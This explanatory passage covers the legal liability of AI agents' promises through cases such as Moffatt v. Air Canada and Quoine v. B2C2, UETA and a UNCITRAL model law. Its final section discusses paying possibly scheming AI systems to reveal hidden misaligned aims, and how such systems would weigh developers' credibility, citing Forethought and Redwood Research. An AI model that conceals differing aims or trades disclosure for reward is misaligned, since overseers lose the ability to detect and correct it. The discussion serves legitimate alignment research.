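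An agent's promise is worth more if the other side can hold the agent's principal responsible. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. It refused to pay Moffatt.

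In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

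The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and Moffatt had reasonably relied on what it said. The chatbot had misdescribed an existing policy rather than negotiated a new deal, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. The decision therefore doesn't establish that companies must keep every promise their agents make.

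Some of the basic rules for agents that transact on people's behalf are older than language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts between electronic agents even if no person reviewed the terms. Anthropic therefore goes too far when it writes that policy and legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet".

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency trading platform had breached its contract by cancelling trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. To decide whether the trader who profited had known about the other side's mistake, the court looked at what the trader's programmer had known, because the program did only what the programmer had specified. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, whose developers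 can't foresee each offer it will make.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting that begins to address this problem. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because an automated system made it. The model law also limits a party's right to rely on an action by the system that its user couldn't reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. It is a template, and has legal force only where a country enacts it.

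Cases are harder when an agent exceeds its mandate, for example when a buyer's agent with a limit of 70 agrees to pay 80. If the agent is human, courts in many countries can hold the buyer to the deal if the buyer's own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the agent had that authority. A seller who has seen the limit can hardly claim this, so showing the mandate protects the buyer as well as strengthening its bargaining position. How far courts will apply the same reasoning to AI agents is unsettled.

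### Promises made to an AI system

An AI system may also need to judge whether a human promise is genuine, for example if a developer offers it a reward for revealing that its aims differ from what the developer intended. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains that this is difficult because developers routinely test models in invented situations, control much of what they see, and face no laws against defrauding them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that a system that doubts a promise will need a larger reward, for example one four times as large if it thinks there is only a 25% chance that the developer will keep its promise. Forethought proposes that companies reserve a pair of tags for statements that they commit not to make deceptively, block outsiders from using the tags, log each use and publish regular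 reports on compliance. But a system would still have to believe that the policy was real, and its developer could have faked the evidence. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that the system doesn't have to rely on a long-term promise.
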